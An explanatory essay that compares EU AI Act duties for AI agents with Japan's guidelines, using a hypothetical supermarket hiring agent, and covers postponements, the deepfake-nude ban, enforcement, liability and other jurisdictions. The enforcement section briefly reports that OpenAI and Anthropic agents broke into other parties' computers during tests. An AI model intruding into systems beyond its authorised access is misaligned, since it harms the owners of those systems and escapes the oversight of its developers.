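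Suppose a supermarket chain in Lyon gets 3,000 applications for 40 jobs. It rents an agent that reads the CVs, scores the applicants, rejects the lowest scorers and books interviews with the highest.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a recruitment tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it, while one that only schedules interviews or acknowledges applications is exempt. The chain's agent does all three, so the whole system is clearly high-risk. Adding a human approval step doesn't change that, because the agent's purpose stays the same and human oversight is already required of high-risk systems.

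The company that sells the agent is the provider, and the chain is the "deployer", the Act's word for anyone who uses an AI system professionally.

| | EU: the provider must | EU: the deployer must | Japan's guidelines ask companies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use: risk | Assess and reduce risks, and check the data for bias | Follow the instructions and use suitable data | Assess risks and watch for bias |
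| Before use: people | Design the agent so that a person can oversee and stop it | Appoint a competent person to do so, and inform staff and their representatives | Involve human judgement where suitable |
| Before use: proof | Write technical documentation, declare that the agent complies, and register it | Assess the effect on fundamental rights, if it is a public body | Keep documentation |
| During use: records | Make the agent log its activity automatically | Keep the logs for at least six months | Keep logs as far as is reasonable |
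| During use: applicants | Give the deployer clear information | Tell applicants about the AI, and explain decisions on request | Do much the same |
| During use: faults | Correct them, and report serious incidents to the authorities | Stop using a dangerous agent, and tell the provider and the authorities | Correct them and share information |

The two sets of rules are closer than people usually assume. The Japanese guidelines also ask businesses that use AI to help evaluate people to disclose this to them and explain the result on request. The main difference is that a chain in Osaka can ignore the guidelines without being fined, while one in Lyon would risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the EU rules.

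Correcting harm after it happens also works badly in hiring. Both France and Japan ban sex discrimination in recruitment, but a rejected applicant sees only a rejection email. She doesn't know how the agent scored her or the other 2,999 applicants, so she has little reason to complain and no evidence if she does. Under the Act, someone should have checked the agent for bias before she applied, and an inspector could ask for the logs.

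The provider of a hiring agent normally certifies its own product, which weakens the safeguard. The Act's high-risk duties also don't apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, the applicant in Lyon must rely on older laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions.

### When an agent has no fixed purpose

Few companies will buy a separate agent for every task. Suppose the chain already has a general office agent that nobody designed or sold as a hiring tool, and a manager asks it to pick the best 100 applicants.

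Under the draft guidelines, whether an agent is high-risk depends first on how the provider presented it. If the provider advertised the agent for all kinds of work and didn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, it counts as high-risk, especially where such uses are foreseeable. A provider can exclude these uses if it does so clearly everywhere, but a line in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertisements show the agent sorting CVs.

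If the provider did exclude hiring, the chain changes the agent's purpose by using it to choose staff. The chain then legally becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties, including technical documentation for software it didn't build and can't inspect.

Under a 2026 amendment, the original provider must normally help by sharing documentation, explaining known weaknesses and giving access for testing. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it owes none of this if it had "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its agent into a high-risk system. The chain would therefore have the most duties and the least help in the situation that a careless manager is likely to create. A provider could prevent much of this by making the agent refuse to rank applicants.

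Tasks that pass between agents are harder still. The draft guidelines work if someone planned the arrangement, such as one agent that reads CVs and another that ranks them. But an agent may decide to ask another company's agent to look up an applicant's social media. The deployer would still be responsible for using the first agent properly, but the second agent's provider may not have known that its agent was helping to choose staff, so its duties are unclear. *Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises the Act for relying on a fixed "intended purpose" when agents reach goals by routes that nobody programmed.

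### Slower and faster than Japan

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed them by 16 months. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. They also postponed the duties for high-risk AI inside products such as machinery by a year, to 2 August 2028.

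AI agents used in hiring will therefore come under the high-risk rules more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every eight months, it will quadruple during the postponement alone.

Measured from Operator's release in January 2025, neither Japan nor the EU is consistently faster:

| Step | Months after Operator |
|---|---|
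| EU duties for general-purpose models apply | 6 |
| Japan's guidelines first define an agent | 14 |
| AI Office can enforce the duties for models | 18 |
| Japan's guidelines divide tasks for agents between companies (planned) | 26 |
| EU high-risk duties apply to hiring and similar uses | 34 |

The EU moved fastest in regulating AI models. Lawmakers added those rules late in the negotiations, and partly by luck, the rules took effect just as agents were arriving. The EU will be slowest with rules that depend on how people use AI, where even Japan's yearly revisions are faster.

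Existing products may get longer to comply. As originally drafted, the Act applies to most high-risk systems already on the market only once their design changes significantly. An agent that gets a new model every few months might soon meet that condition, but its provider has a reason to call each change minor.

### How long a ban took

The Omnibus also added a ban to the Act. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that makes child sexual abuse material. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), providers can't sell an image generator in the EU unless it has adequate safeguards against these images, such as abuse detection.

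Fake nudes were already a problem when the EU negotiated the AI Act. In June 2019, an anonymous programmer released DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. The programmer withdrew it within days, but copies and imitations spread. In September 2023, families in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that boys had made such images of more than 20 local girls. EU negotiators were then finishing the Act, and they settled for a duty to label deepfakes. A separate 2024 law required EU countries to criminalize sharing such images by June 2027.

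The Grok scandal followed around the end of 2025. On 11 March 2026, members of the European Parliament agreed on a ban. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* calls the ban a direct result of the scandal. Parliament and the EU's governments settled the whole package in May. Parliament gave final approval in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release.

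The ban came about seven and a half years after the first well-known app, but only 11 months after the Grok scandal. Lawmakers had known about the problem throughout but had lacked political pressure to act. A bill to amend the Act also happened to be going through Parliament already, and a new bill would probably have taken longer.

The EU's rule against fake nudes took eleven months, about as long as Japan takes to revise its guidelines once, and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. This shows that binding law can keep up with a yearly revision cycle when the rule is narrow and the public is angry. Rules for agents are harder to write because the access an agent should have depends on its task and abilities, whereas a fake nude does the same harm whatever software made it.

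### The flexible parts

The Commission must review the Act's list of high-risk uses every year and can add to it without a new law, through a "delegated act". Parliament and the member governments then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. But the Commission can only add uses within the eight existing areas. It could add a new kind of hiring agent, but covering a shopping agent that empties people's bank accounts would probably require an amendment to the Act itself.

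Technical standards are meant to turn general duties into detailed instructions. European standards bodies write them and can update them without going back to Parliament. Regulators presume that a provider who follows them complies with the matching part of the Act.

The code of practice works similarly for models. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets its legal duties. Meta refused to sign in July 2025 and still has to meet them. The EU therefore also uses soft law, but backs it with binding duties, whereas Japan doesn't require a company that rejects its guidelines to do anything in their place.

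Guidelines and technical standards can also delay the law. Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for the high-risk guidelines and published only a draft in May. The technical standards were late too, and the Commission gave this as a main reason for postponing the duties. It would have been unfair to fine companies before explaining what they had to do, but this meant no one had to comply until both the guidelines and the standards were finished.

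### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia received one (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

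According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about their agents' intrusions, but the AI Office judged these documents insufficient. The formal requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Commission also asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

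A power to demand information evidently doesn't produce a full account at once. The first requests went out quickly, about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, but three months later the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been.

It is unclear how the EU first learned of the intrusions. Officials said both companies had told the Commission before going public, Euronext reported. But Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Both accounts could be true if the officials didn't share the news, and in either case the companies chose when to disclose the intrusions.

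A company that refuses a request risks a fine for that alone. The AI Office can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, order changes and have the model taken off the market. Fines for model developers can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million. There is no public sign that the AI Office has fined anyone yet, and it prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

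The investigation could fail because the Act may not apply to the intrusions. The Act exempts research and testing before release, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers the intrusions because they happened during tests. The counterargument is that a test stops being internal once an agent breaks into someone else's computers. If the lawyers are right, Europe's binding law doesn't cover the worst agent incidents of the year, and Japan's draft duties could have the same gap.

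Staffing is another problem. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, though the EU was hiring more. National authorities are further behind. Yicai reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their central contact point.

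According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office supervises an agent if one company built both the agent and its underlying model. National authorities supervise most other agents. If the Lyon chain's hiring agent comes from a small French company and runs on an American model, a French authority will be responsible for the agent and the AI Office for the model. Both regulators could be needed to find a fault in how the agent and the model work together.

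### Compensation without proof of carelessness

The revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier to claim compensation for damage caused by software. Unlike Japan's product liability law, it covers software, including AI that runs on a remote server. As in Japan, victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. The directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

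Under the directive, a court can also order a company to disclose evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't. It can make a similar presumption when a case's technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If a home assistant agent turned off a family's freezer and deleted their photographs, for example, the family wouldn't need to find out which line of code caused the damage.

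Under the directive, though, only people can claim, and only for injury, property damage and the loss of data they don't use for work. The retailer with too much ice cream couldn't claim, because its loss is commercial. The applicant whom the hiring agent wrongly rejected couldn't either, because losing the chance of a job is neither injury nor property damage. The Commission had proposed a second directive to help with claims based on negligence, but decided in 2025 to withdraw it. Europeans therefore still depend on contracts and ordinary negligence law for most everyday losses that agents cause, much as people in Japan do.

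### South Korea and California

Binding AI rules have been delayed outside the EU too, but not everywhere. South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect 13 months later, in January 2026. The government then promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000). California was quicker. Its governor vetoed a strict bill on advanced AI in September 2024 and signed a narrower one a year later, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But most of the incidents it defines involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so it may not cover an agent that quietly enters a company's network. South Korea moved quickly by putting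 off penalties, and California by regulating far fewer companies and risks. Japan's draft is closer to California's law, which suggests that the Diet could pass it fairly quickly.

### The case for and against binding law

The strongest argument for binding law is that it helps regulators get information. Japan's government asked companies about harmful uses of AI, and some didn't cooperate. The EU's AI Office also found voluntary answers inadequate, but it could then send a request backed by fines. Businesses that build on someone else's model and people who work with AI companies can also report violations through a secure channel. Such a channel might have helped in the OpenAI case, where one team had seen the warning signs weeks before the company understood them.

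The law also applies to foreign companies. Developers outside the EU must appoint a representative there. According to The Next Web, Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to give the EU access to its Mythos model, which officials had been requesting for months. During that time, a Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would soon be able to insist on access (IAPP). Anthropic may have agreed for other reasons, but the fact that this power was only two months away may have helped the Commission's case. There are political limits to enforcing rules against foreign companies. After the EU fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. Japan would probably be at least as cautious as the EU about fining American companies.

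Minimum requirements for unwilling companies are useful only if someone checks that the companies meet them. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaigners and researchers warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build up its capacity to verify those claims. Japan AISI would need the same capacity to enforce Japan's planned duties.

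Cost is a serious objection for small providers. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment put compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, which together come to between 5 and 9 percent of the price. But a supporting study estimated that a company without a quality management system would have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. A start-up with a single hiring agent can't spread this cost over hundreds of products, as a large software company can. These estimates also predate today's agents, which change more often and may need checking again after each major change.

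Outdated categories do less damage than critics suggest where the law names a harm or a sensitive use, because a use such as hiring will still be sensitive in ten years. They do more damage where the law depends on a system having a fixed purpose or on a clear split between provider and deployer. Amending the Act can fix this, but each amendment makes the law less predictable, and predictability is one of the main reasons to have binding rules. When the EU postponed the August 2026 deadline by 16 months, companies that had prepared for it had spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that had done nothing gained time. If the EU moves the deadline again, more companies will decide to wait before preparing.
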